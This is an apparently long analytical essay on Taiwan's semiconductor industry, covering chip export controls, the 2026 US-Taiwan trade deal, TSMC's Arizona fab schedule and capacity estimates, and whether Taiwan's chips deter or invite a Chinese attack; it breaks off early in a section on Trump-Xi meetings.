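Taipei has tried once to use chip exports for its own purposes. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, wanted to downgrade Taiwan's representative office and move it from Pretoria, the capital, to Johannesburg. On 23 September 2025, Taiwan's trade regulator announced that most chips sold to South Africa would need prior approval. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) called it the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country close to China.

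The economics ministry suspended the measure after two days, on 25 September, when the foreign ministry explained that South Africa had asked for negotiations about the office (BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025)). The curbs were not due to start until late November, so Taiwan never withheld any chips.

If the foreign ministry's account is right, the threat worked because it got South Africa to negotiate. African Business' *Taiwan hits South Africa with chip export controls* (2025) reports a less flattering explanation, that officials feared political interference in the chip trade would undermine confidence in TSMC. Both may be true. TSMC's business depends on customers believing that their orders will arrive whatever their governments do, and a dispute over an office in Pretoria was a poor reason to risk that confidence.

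The South Africa episode reveals little about what Taipei could do with AI chips. The measure covered 47 products, according to O'Kane's *Taiwan pauses proposed South Africa export controls* (2025), including ordinary parts such as diodes, which South Africa could have bought elsewhere. Experts saw little risk to the country, according to TechCentral's *South Africa faces Taiwan chip export curbs* (2025). Taiwan's chokepoint is leading-edge chips, but the largest customers for those are American, and Taipei could hardly threaten them without endangering the American protection it relies on. Even so, in November 2025 Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said that chip controls were "among the options under assessment" if other countries harmed Taiwan's interests (Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025)).

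### Protection and investment

"Allied" is a loose term here. The United States has no duty to defend Taiwan. Taiwan has also not signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a 2026 US initiative to secure the AI supply chain, though it endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate joint statement. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have signed.

American officials have also said openly that they expect something in return for protecting Taiwan. In January 2026, when the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal that exchanged lower tariffs for Taiwanese investment, Lutnick said on television that President Trump was the key to protecting Taiwan, "so they need to make him happy", Newsmax reported. Trump has claimed that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry, and his officials have demanded that 40% of chip manufacturing move to the United States by 2028.

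Washington has a serious case for moving some chip production home, because a war or an earthquake in Taiwan could cut off much of its supply. Both American parties support this. Even an essay from the Stimson Center that calls the talk of theft inaccurate and self-defeating agrees that such dependence is "inherently risky" and that the investment makes sense. The United States might also have to fight for Taiwan's fabs, so it can reasonably ask for a few on its own territory.

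Taipei replies that it has been a partner all along. Taiwan's foundries helped American chip designers grow, and American companies still collect more than half of the world's chip revenue. Chips account for roughly a fifth of Taiwan's economy, so meeting the demand to move 40% of the industry would mean giving up a large part of the country's income. Taiwanese officials called that target impossible in February 2026. Kung accepts "a moderate global footprint" for the island's chipmakers, to serve orders from local markets, but insists that Taiwan will remain the centre of production.

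*All-In on AI* judges that Washington's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States, and the other Stimson essay describes how. Prominent Americans say openly that the island's fate will stop mattering once enough production has moved. This unsettles the public, weakens politicians in every party who favour close ties with Washington, and makes pro-Beijing arguments more believable. Neither essay gives survey figures, so they are better evidence that trust has fallen than of how far it has fallen.

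So far this distrust has not loosened the controls. Over the same two years, Taipei put Huawei and SMIC on its list, promised to make AI chip smuggling a crime and agreed to align its rules with Washington's. But it made some of those promises in a trade deal, under the threat of tariffs. A later Taiwanese government could find them hard to defend to voters who doubt that the United States would keep its own promises.

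## How far do fabs outside Taiwan reduce the dependence?

In the January 2026 trade deal, Taiwan mainly promised to build chip plants in the United States, and TSMC has since raised its planned investment there to $265 billion. Under the schedule announced so far, roughly an eighth of TSMC's leading-edge capacity would be outside Taiwan by the end of 2028 and a fifth by the end of 2030. The share of AI chips that could be finished without Taiwan would be smaller, because packaging is moving abroad later than wafer fabrication.

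### The January 2026 deal

The United States agreed to cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. In return, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), Taiwanese chipmakers and other companies will invest $250 billion directly, and another $250 billion will bring over the rest of the chip supply chain. The second sum is a different kind of money. HotHardware's *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants* describes it as financing support and government-backed credit guarantees, which means that lenders get their money back if a project fails. Guarantees worth $250 billion could produce far less than $250 billion of factories if few suppliers want to move. (HotHardware credits both sums to TSMC alone, but the Commerce Department's wording covers Taiwanese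 companies in general.)

The deal also ties exemptions from any future chip tariff to construction in the United States. Under the terms the Commerce Department published in January, a Taiwanese company building a fab there may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity tariff-free during construction, and up to 1.5 times once the fab is finished. TSMC can therefore continue to supply much of the American market from Taiwan as long as it keeps building in Arizona.

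It is hard to tell how much of the expansion the deal caused. The Commerce Department credits the deal for TSMC's latest $100 billion, pledged in July 2026. When C.C. Wei announced the money in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he cited demand from American customers, which would be enough to justify the investment in the current shortage. He also told analysts that there was no firm schedule and that the pace would depend on the market. The later plants are therefore closer to an option than a commitment, and a slump in AI spending could delay them by years.

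If half of TSMC's current capital budget of $60–64 billion went to Arizona every year, spending the pledged $265 billion would take more than eight years.

At the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of the Arizona site on 4 December 2026, President Trump said several times that TSMC would spend $365 billion. Wei had joked earlier at the event, "Every time you meet with POTUS, you need to add $100 billion." The company confirmed afterwards that its plan was still $265 billion, according to AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*, and TSMC's page about the site gives the same figure.

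### Arizona, fab by fab

| Plant | Process | State at the end of 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Built; TSMC is installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction since April 2025 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm and A16 | At the permit stage in January 2026 | No date |
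| Fifth and sixth fabs | A14 and later | Ground broken for the site's fifth phase in December 2026 | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | At the permit stage in January 2026 | No date |
| Second packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Planned | No date |
| Four or more further plants | 2 nm or better, and packaging | Announced in July 2026 | No date |

A16 and A14 are TSMC's names for its next processes, roughly 1.6 nm and 1.4 nm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* lists the processes for the third to sixth fabs as planned in April 2025. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives the permit stages. If the "fifth phase" is the fifth fab of the April 2025 plan, it will make A14 chips, but TSMC may have changed the order since.

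TSMC has brought its Arizona schedule forward more than once, which is unusual for such a project. It first expected to produce 2 nm chips there by the end of the decade. In October 2025, Wei said the company was preparing to bring the process there sooner, according to Nikkei Asia's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. UDN now gives 2028 as the earliest date for the third fab. The second fab is also slightly ahead of its previous schedule.

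The final number of fabs is less certain than the official announcements suggest. The Commerce Department counts 12 plants, including packaging. Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) divides the 12 into ten fabs and two packaging plants, which assumes that all four of the newest additions will make wafers. But Wei told an analyst in July that his "four or more" covered both fabs and packaging. Ten is therefore the state's interpretation of the plan, and the actual number of fabs could be lower.

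TSMC is building faster in Taiwan than abroad, and the 13 fabs and packaging plants on the way there make up around 70% of its pipeline. It is also adding capacity faster in Taiwan for the 3 nm process, which Arizona's second fab will use. A new 3 nm fab in Tainan will open in the first half of 2027, before the one in Arizona, and UDN reports plans for another there in the first half of 2028. Arizona's output will grow quickly, but its share of TSMC's total output will grow much more slowly.

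### What still ties Arizona to Taiwan

Packaging is the step that most ties fabs outside Taiwan to the island. TSMC's original $65 billion plan for Arizona had no packaging plant. The company added two only in March 2025, when it raised the plan to $165 billion (TSMC, 2025), and by then the first fab had been running for several months. Packaging is also short outside America. Wei said in July 2026 that capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival method as relief.

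The agreement between TSMC and Amkor should help sooner than TSMC's own plants, because it allows TSMC to buy packaging and testing from Amkor's campus in Arizona. But CoWoS, the packaging technique these plants need to reproduce, keeps changing. TSMC's largest CoWoS packages today have a base 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The company plans one 14 times that area for 2028, with room for up to 20 stacks of HBM, according to UDN. An Arizona plant that could package today's accelerators might be unable to package the ones customers want by the time it opened.

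TSMC's fabs abroad also depend on research in Taiwan. TSMC starts each new process there because the first production lines have to work closely with the research teams, as Wei explained in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He says it takes five to seven years to develop a process like A14, build the capacity and bring it to high volume. TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona, but one centre could hardly take over that work in a crisis.

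With enough trained staff, TSMC's Arizona fabs could probably keep making chips without Taiwan on processes that already worked there. TSMC employs about 3,500 people at the site, and the engineers it flew in from Taiwan have been passing on what they know. Moving to the next process without Taiwan would be much harder, so the fabs would slowly fall behind.

Materials tie overseas fabs to Taiwan relatively weakly, since most of the critical ones come from elsewhere. Japanese firms can ship wafers and light-sensitive coatings straight to Phoenix, and AP reports that suppliers have been moving to the area. But overseas fabs, like those in Taiwan, depend on machines that contain rare earths, metals whose export China restricts. According to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), TSMC has begun talking to its equipment suppliers about machines that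 use less of these metals.

Cost is not much of an obstacle for now. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to take two to three percentage points off its gross margin in the next few years and three to four points later. With a gross margin of about 66%, the company can afford that, and it has also secured up to $6.6 billion in American grants.

### Does the N-2 rule still bind?

Taiwanese law also limits what TSMC can take abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2025 Taiwan's parliament passed a law that bars TSMC from exporting its most advanced process and requires government approval for its overseas projects. The N-2 rule is stricter, limiting overseas fabs to processes at least two generations behind the newest one in production in Taiwan.

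How strict this rule is depends on what counts as a generation, because TSMC sells several versions of each process. The company treats A16 as part of its 2 nm family. If each family counts as one generation, the first Arizona fab complies, because its 4 nm process belongs to the 5 nm family, two generations behind 2 nm. The second fab does not comply, because it will start making 3 nm chips in 2027, when Taiwan's newest family will still be 2 nm. The third could open with 2 nm in 2028, which would also put it only one generation behind, because TSMC plans to start A14 production in Taiwan that year.

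The problem disappears if A16 counts as a separate generation. The order is then 3 nm, 2 nm, A16, A14, and both fabs would be two generations behind if A16 and A14 reach production in Taiwan on time. Tom's Hardware reads the law even more loosely and expects TSMC to be free to make both 2 nm and A16 chips in the United States once A14 production begins in Taiwan.

The rule therefore binds, but the announced schedule complies with it only if generations are counted generously. If each process family counts as one generation, Arizona could not make 2 nm chips until the family after A14 arrives. TSMC's last few families have come about three years apart, which puts that at roughly 2031. Washington would be unlikely to accept such a delay, and Taipei has shown no sign of insisting on one.

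Abolishing the rule would change little before 2030 either, because TSMC has its own reasons to start new processes near its researchers. The approval requirement may matter more, because it gives Taiwan's government a say over each new project, whatever process it uses.

### Fabs elsewhere

TSMC's fab in Dresden, Germany, will add nothing to the AI chip supply, because it will make chips for cars and industrial equipment on older processes. TSMC's first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, has made similar specialised chips since late 2024. The second is more relevant, because TSMC now plans to equip it for 3 nm and start volume production in 2028.

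Intel already produces its newest chips in Arizona, but mostly for itself. Samsung has the Tesla contract for its new fab in Texas, which will probably reach volume production before TSMC's third Arizona fab does. Both companies could make accelerators that don't depend on Taiwan, but customers would first have to design chips for their processes. Wei says it takes about five years to go from choosing a new manufacturing partner to high-volume production.

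TSMC has told Texas officials that a property tax reduction would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*. Elon Musk aims to produce a test chip at his Terafab, also planned for Texas, in May or June 2027 and reach volume production in the second half of 2028, but he calls that schedule very uncertain.

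TSMC and Musk have not settled who would run the plant, and Musk has offered at most to sublease part of it to TSMC, according to KSAT's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). The 2028 date is plausible only if TSMC or another experienced manufacturer supplies the process, because TSMC itself took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona fab to volume production.

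### An estimate for 2028 and 2030

TSMC does not publish the planned capacity of each fab, so any estimate of how much production will have moved rests on assumptions. The example below uses these:

- The leading edge means 3 nm or better in both years. This leaves out Arizona's first fab.
- TSMC can process 250,000 such wafers a month in Taiwan at the end of 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter would imply up to 300,000 if a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer $30,000. The lower figure, if anything, flatters the overseas share.
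- Every new fab handles 30,000 wafers a month, half of that at the end of its first year. The original plan for Arizona's first fab was 20,000.
- Nine of the 13 new plants in Taiwan are wafer fabs. Five run at full rate by the end of 2028 and all nine by the end of 2030.
- In Arizona, the second fab is full and the third half full at the end of 2028. Two years later the second, third and fourth are full and the fifth is half full. Japan's 3 nm fab is half full in 2028 and full in 2030.
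- Where local packaging exists, it can handle a third of the overseas wafers in 2028 and three quarters in 2030. This is the weakest assumption, since TSMC has given no opening date for its own American packaging plants.

| TSMC, 3 nm or better | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, wafers a month | 400,000 | 520,000 |
| Arizona, wafers a month | 45,000 | 105,000 |
| Japan, wafers a month | 15,000 | 30,000 |
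| Share of wafers made outside Taiwan | 13% | 21% |
| Share made and packaged outside Taiwan, with local packaging | 4% | 15% |
| The same, without local packaging | 0% | 0% |

The last row is zero because it assumes that the dies would go back to Taiwan for packaging, as most of those for AI accelerators do now. (Phone chips can use simpler packaging, which other countries could provide.)

Delays would lower these figures, but not by much. If every overseas fab opened a year late while Taiwan kept to its schedule, the share of wafers made abroad in 2030 would be 17% instead of 21%. The overseas share would reach about a third if, by 2030, Arizona's second to sixth fabs were all at full capacity, TSMC also had a fab at full capacity in Texas, and Taiwan had completed only six of its nine fabs.

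If Samsung and Intel together held 10% of leading-edge contract work in both years, they would raise the share done outside Taiwan to about 22% in 2028 and 29% in 2030. But some of that work would be phone and laptop processors, and AI developers could not quickly switch those production lines to accelerators.

Published forecasts are somewhat higher, mainly because they measure something else. In April 2025, Wei told investors that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and better would be in Arizona once all six fabs then planned were complete, but he gave no year. In 2024, BCG and SIA forecast that the United States would have 28% of capacity below 10 nm by 2032, but that figure includes Intel's fabs and much older processes. The forecast also came before TSMC raised its plans in either country, and SIA represents companies that were seeking subsidies for American fabs.

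None of these estimates comes close to the American demand that 40% of chip manufacturing move by 2028. Even if the demand covers only TSMC's leading-edge chips, which is the easiest version to meet, the United States would need about 277,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, with Taiwan and Japan as in the table. That is more than nine fabs of the assumed size, and Arizona will have two at 3 nm or better, one of them just starting. Washington could not close the gap with money, because any fab that will produce chips in 2028 has to be well under construction by now. Even on TSMC's accelerated schedule, the third fab needs about three years from groundbreaking to production. Taipei has political reasons to call the target "impossible", but it is right that the deadline cannot be met.

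Even a small share of wafers could still supply many AI accelerators in an emergency, because accelerators use only a modest part of TSMC's output and accounted for less than a fifth of its revenue in 2025. A 30-centimetre wafer holds about 65 dies of eight square centimetres, and at the 45% yield of the earlier textbook example, 29 of them would be good. One fab processing 30,000 such wafers a month would make about 10 million good dies a year, enough for 5 million accelerators with two dies each.

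To get that many, the US government would have to take wafers away from Apple and other customers, and the accelerator's design would already have to work on the fab's process. The dies would also need HBM from South Korea and a plant to package them. A large packaging plant in Arizona would therefore help more than a fourth wafer fab.

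## Do Taiwan's chips protect it from attack or invite one?

Many people in Taipei and Washington believe that Taiwan's chips make an attack less likely, because the world needs them too badly for China to risk a war. They call this protection the silicon shield. A newer argument is that the chips give Beijing a reason to cut off the supply for everyone, because American AI depends on Taiwan and China can no longer buy the best chips made there.

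Taiwan's chips give Beijing some reason to attack and some reason not to, but its political reasons for wanting the island probably matter more than either. Still, export controls have slightly weakened the protection the chips provide and made Taiwan a slightly more tempting target.

### Addison's silicon shield

Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong, made the phrase "silicon shield" popular. *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000) describes a defence the island already had, whatever Washington decided about a missile shield for East Asia. Taiwan was by then the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. Addison argued that an attack on TSMC or on computer makers such as Acer and Quanta would therefore also hurt IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco, and would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology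 companies.

Addison thought this dependence made it "highly probable" that Washington would fight for Taiwan, though it had never promised to. He compared the island with Kuwait, which an American-led coalition had freed from Iraq in 1991, mainly, in his view, to protect the oil supply. The United States would need Japan's support, and he expected Japanese companies' reliance on Taiwanese contractors to help secure it.

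Eight months later, Addison was more confident, writing in the Taipei Times (2001) that China's "hands are tied" and that American intervention was "certain". President George W. Bush had just said that the US military would protect Taiwan. Addison also expected business leaders to lobby for Taiwan, including Michael Dell, whose company had bought $4.5 billion of computer parts there in 2000. A book and later a documentary followed. According to the Taipei Times (2009), the documentary argued that the chip had guaranteed Taiwan's survival.

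China's own need for chips hardly appears in the original article. Addison thought that Jiang Zemin, China's president and a former electronics minister, would understand what an attack would do to the global supply chain, but the victims he listed were American, Japanese and European. Later writers added China to the list. The silicon shield of today therefore combines two mechanisms, and either can fail without the other:

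- **Chinese dependence.** China would lose chips that its own industry needs.
- **American dependence.** The United States would fight to keep the chips it needs, so China has to expect a much larger war.

### What would China lose?

China imported more than $100 billion worth of chips from Taiwan in 2021, many of them for the phones, computers and other electronics that its factories assemble. When Beijing punished Taiwan for US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022, it banned citrus fruit and some fish from the island and stopped selling it natural sand, but it did not restrict the chip trade. So Beijing avoids hurting its own industry in a limited dispute, but it might accept far more economic damage in a war over what it regards as national territory.

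Research on trade and war doesn't settle the question either. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* finds strong evidence that trade calms relations between states, but it also discusses an objection. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a state can use another's one-sided dependence to coerce it, and later realists such as Kenneth Waltz added that vulnerability leads to conflict.

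In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) summarise their own study, which refines the claim. They find that deterrence depends on whether the traded goods come from chokepoints, and that the volume of trade is a poor deterrent. Russia's large energy trade did not stop it from invading Ukraine, and it later found other buyers. An invader can also seize and use oil wells and farmland, but a captured fab would still need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. They argue that if TSMC could work with Taiwanese inputs alone, the incentives would favour an invasion.

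This is a good answer if China wants the fabs for itself, but not if it mainly wants the United States to lose them, because idle fabs would serve that purpose as well as working ones.

Export controls have reduced what China would lose in AI by attacking Taiwan, since they already keep the best accelerators from Chinese buyers. Smugglers still get some chips through, and The Straits Times reports that American officials allege billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware has reached China. Taipei's planned criminal penalties would shrink that trade. Most of what China still stands to lose is ordinary chips, which matter a great deal to its economy but much less to its position in AI.

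### Would the United States fight for chips?

Addison's main evidence was the crisis of 1996, when China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait before the island's first free presidential election and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. He saw the deployment partly as a warning to China not to disrupt Taiwan's exports. That is hard to confirm, because the United States had also sent warships to the strait in the 1950s, before Taiwan made any chips.

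The United States has other reasons to care about Taiwan, which would remain even if factories in Arizona made every chip that Americans use. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, lists four that US administrations have given: geography, symbolism, economic interests and political interests. Taiwan lies between Japan and the Philippines, which both have US defence treaties, and Chinese control of the island would weaken the defences of both. Another Brookings paper (2026) warns that American allies in the region would lose faith in US commitments. Some might then accommodate China, and others might develop nuclear weapons.

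AI has nonetheless made chips more important in the American debate. An op-ed from CNAS (2026), a security think tank, calls Taiwan the "factory floor" of American leadership in AI and notes that this role was largely invisible during Trump's first term. Some Americans see that dependence as a danger to their own country, a worry stated in the title of Goldstein (2026), *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*.

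The comparison with Kuwait is also flawed, because fabs are far more delicate than oil wells. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells as they withdrew in 1991, and Kuwait needed about two years to restore its output. American forces could perhaps save Taiwan, and with it the chance of making chips there again, but they could hardly keep production going during the war. American dependence on the chips is therefore a strong reason for Washington to prevent an attack, but a weaker reason to join the fighting once the fabs have stopped. Chinese planners can work this out too.

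Yun Sun, who directs the China programme at the Stimson Center, believes that fear of American intervention and the Chinese military's inability to defeat US forces have done most to restrain Beijing. In an article described by the Taipei Times (2026), she argues that Washington has become indifferent to Taiwan and that Beijing could see this as an opportunity. If she is right, the shield depends far more on what Beijing expects the United States to do than on the chips China itself would lose.

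### The argument in one line

A simple inequality can hold both mechanisms and the temptation to cut off a rival. It is only an illustration. Suppose that Beijing compares an attack with leaving things as they are. Then an attack pays only if

*pV* + *R* > *W* + *qK* + *L*

- *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, and *V* is the value of unification to Beijing.
- *R* is the relative gain in AI from cutting off the United States.
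- *W* is the cost of a war with Taiwan alone.
- *q* is the chance that the United States intervenes, and *K* is the extra cost to China if it does.
- *L* is the cost of China's own chip losses.

The inequality shows whether a policy makes an attack more or less attractive, although nobody can measure its terms in common units and leaders don't decide on war by adding them up. *R* is not multiplied by *p* because Chinese forces could stop the fabs even if they failed to take the island.

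Export controls lower *L*, because China has fewer good chips to lose, and raise *R*, because the United States has more of an advantage to lose. Both changes make an attack more attractive. Moving fabs abroad makes an attack less attractive by lowering *R*, since a cut-off would hurt the United States less. But if Americans would fight partly for the chips, it also lowers *q*, which makes an attack more attractive.

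The numbers in this table are invented, with *V* = 100, *p* = 0.5, *W* = 30 and *K* = 80 throughout.

| Case | *R* | *q* | *L* | Gains from attack | Costs of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No export controls | 10 | 0.50 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Export controls | 20 | 0.50 | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Controls and relocation, US commitment nearly as firm | 10 | 0.45 | 5 | 60 | 71 |
| Controls and relocation, US commitment much weaker | 10 | 0.30 | 5 | 60 | 59 |

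In this example, export controls shrink the margin of safety from 20 to 5. Relocation widens it again if American commitment hardly changes, but in the last row, where commitment falls further, China would gain by attacking. Relocation makes Taiwan less safe if it reduces the chance of American intervention by more than the fall in *R* divided by *K*, which here is 10/80, or 12.5 percentage points.

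The true limit would be tighter, because American intervention also makes a Chinese victory less likely. If China has a 70% chance of success against Taiwan alone and a 30% chance when the United States joins in, then *p* = 0.7 − 0.4*q*, and the dividing line becomes 10/(80 + 0.4 × 100), or about 8 percentage points. A fairly small loss of American interest in the island could therefore undo the benefit of relocation. This makes it dangerous to say that Taiwan will no longer matter once the fabs have moved, whatever the fabs themselves contribute.

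(The inequality leaves out any value that China might get from running captured fabs, which is what proposals to destroy them in an invasion are meant to remove.)

### The case that the shield has become a target

In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Georgetown University, argue in effect that *R* has grown dangerously large. They write that many American officials in both parties think artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, may arrive within a few years and give its owner a decisive advantage. The United States has therefore tried to slow China down by denying it chips.

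They cite signs that this has worked. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked enough. But the American lead depends on chips from Taiwan, which is close to China. If Chinese leaders came to believe they were falling permanently behind, they could try to slow the United States in turn. Taking Taiwan would then both achieve unification and end the American lead in AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point to China's restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 as a sign that Beijing was already more willing to escalate.

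On this view, doing nothing is no longer safe for Beijing, because Beijing loses more ground every year it waits. An attack would avoid that loss, which counts towards *R*.

They argued that the opportunity will not last. They doubted that the United States could gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. After that, a cut-off would do less damage, so Beijing has a reason to act before the overseas fabs mature. Several political dates fall in the same period. Xi Jinping has ordered the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to be ready for an invasion by 2027, the Communist Party holds a congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

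The closing-window argument is the weakest part of the case because it includes the fall in *R* but leaves out the fall in *q*. If Washington will care less about Taiwan once US fabs are running, Beijing gains by waiting, because it would face a smaller risk of war with the United States and China's chip industry would be further along. The window is also closing slowly. On the estimate given earlier, only about a fifth of TSMC's leading-edge wafers, and an even smaller share of finished AI chips, will come from outside Taiwan at the end of 2030, so *R* would still be large.

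Beijing would have a reason to hurry if it expected AI to decide the contest within two or three years, and the progress of construction in Arizona would then hardly matter. The argument that chips make Taiwan a target therefore depends mainly on what Chinese leaders believe about AI, and American leaders are encouraging them to see it as decisive. Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" (SI), said at a press conference on 20 November 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

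### Why Beijing might still hold back

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick raise most of the objections themselves, starting with the point that Taiwan is above all a political question for Beijing. The Party claimed the island decades before TSMC existed and has staked its legitimacy on unification. A week before he met Trump in November 2026, Xi called unification a historic mission that Beijing wanted to achieve peacefully. If *V* is much larger than *R*, a change in *R* affects the decision only when it is already close.

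Taiwan's "silicon shield" would not deter Chinese leaders who valued unification enough to accept losing some chip imports. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, has argued that Beijing does not act in ways that seem rational to people in democracies. But politics can also restrain Beijing, since Xi could lose his position if an invasion failed.

Chinese leaders may not expect AI to be decisive. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick observed in 2025 that China seemed more interested in putting AI to use, for example in robots, than in racing towards general intelligence, though AI has advanced a good deal since then. In November 2026 Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That suggests he takes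 the technology seriously, but not that he thinks he is about to lose a decisive race. The two presidents also agreed to draw up "joint guardrails" on AI. If these slowed American development at all, Beijing would get part of *R* without a war.

China would also lose its own chip imports in a war. The controls cover advanced processors but leave most of the ordinary chip trade in place, so *L* is well above zero. China could replace some of these chips, because its foundries are strongest in older processes, but it would have to do so while fighting a war and probably facing sanctions. An attack would also improve China's relative position in AI less than the target argument implies, because American data centres would keep the accelerators they already had.

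Doubts about the PLA reduce *p*. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mention corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience. In January 2026, after they wrote, Beijing announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, its most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Both had combat experience from fighting Vietnam. Their fall left only Xi and one other member on the commission that commands the armed forces. An invasion across the strait would require the navy, air force, army and missile forces to work together, and new commanders need time to learn how to coordinate them.

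The purge makes a planned attack less likely in the next year or two, but it could make a misjudged one more likely later. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may not want to tell Xi that an invasion would fail. The *p* in the inequality is Xi's own estimate, which could then be too high.

### What the H200 sales changed

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. TSMC makes the H200, which belongs to the generation before Blackwell. In principle the sales partly reversed both harmful effects of the export controls. If China buys accelerators made in Taiwan, it has more to lose in a war, so *L* rises, and it falls behind less quickly, so *R* shrinks.

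In practice the sales probably changed little. The H200 is two generations behind Rubin, so its buyers would still trail American companies. Beijing also showed limited interest, at first holding up imports and pressing companies to prefer domestic chips. This suggests that Chinese officials were trying to reduce *L* and that losing the H200 would not deter them much.

Chips that China has already received don't add to *L*, because they would keep working after an attack. Only the prospect of further deliveries deters an attack. Pham and Scholten describe the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A large purchase followed by a new ban would be the worst outcome for Taiwan, since China would have the chips and no future deliveries to lose.

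By late 2026 Beijing had little reason to count on American chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over the objections of China's foreign and commerce ministries, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The stricter foundry rule followed on 19 November. On 20 November Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

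Trump added that China would make its own chips if the United States refused to sell them, which is the best argument for the sales. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also favours them, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a harder line towards China. Steady sales could keep Chinese companies reliant on chips from Taiwan and slow the development of domestic replacements. They would also give China more computing power, including for military uses that could raise *p*. A small supply that Beijing can rely on would strengthen the shield more than a large one that Washington may stop at any time.

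### Taipei's campaign to be indispensable

Taiwan's leaders have embraced the idea that the chip industry protects the island. The government of Tsai Ing-wen, president until 2024, called it a "divine mountain that guards the nation". Her successor, Lai Ching-te, said at the opening of a Micron plant in October 2026 that the more the world needs AI, the more it needs Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities* (2026)).

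Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung has taken the same message abroad. In *Why Taiwan Is Critical to the U.S.–China AI Competition*, he borrows Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang's comparison of the AI industry to a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. An article in the American journal Foreign Affairs, summarised in Digi24's *Alianța care decide viitorul AI și echilibrul tehnologic global*, makes the same comparison. It calls Taiwan's chips indispensable to American AI and says that Taiwanese companies assemble about 90% of the world's AI servers.

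The campaign may well raise *q*, as intended. But if Taiwan is indispensable to American AI, it is also a better target for anyone who wants to hurt American AI, so *R* rises too. Relocation lowers both. With the numbers in the table, if *R* rises by 10 points, *q* must rise by at least 12.5 percentage points for Taiwan to be any safer.

Taipei also has to make this case to an American government that wants to depend less on Taiwan. At a chip trade show in September, Lai said that Taiwanese companies were expanding abroad to "let resilience create shared prosperity". Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, said that companies now had to think about how to "make with Taiwan, not in Taiwan". Tien Wu, the chief operating officer of the packaging company ASE, agreed and did not think companies had a choice. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) also quotes Deputy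 Foreign Minister Francois Wu, who said that Taiwan used technology "to connect with the world, not to control it". Taipei wants other countries to depend on its chips without feeling threatened by that dependence, and the same concern may have helped end its export curbs on South Africa.

### What Trump and Xi said about Taiwan in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November, and Taiwan came up each time. In May Xi warned that their countries could "come into conflict" if Washington mishandled the issue, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

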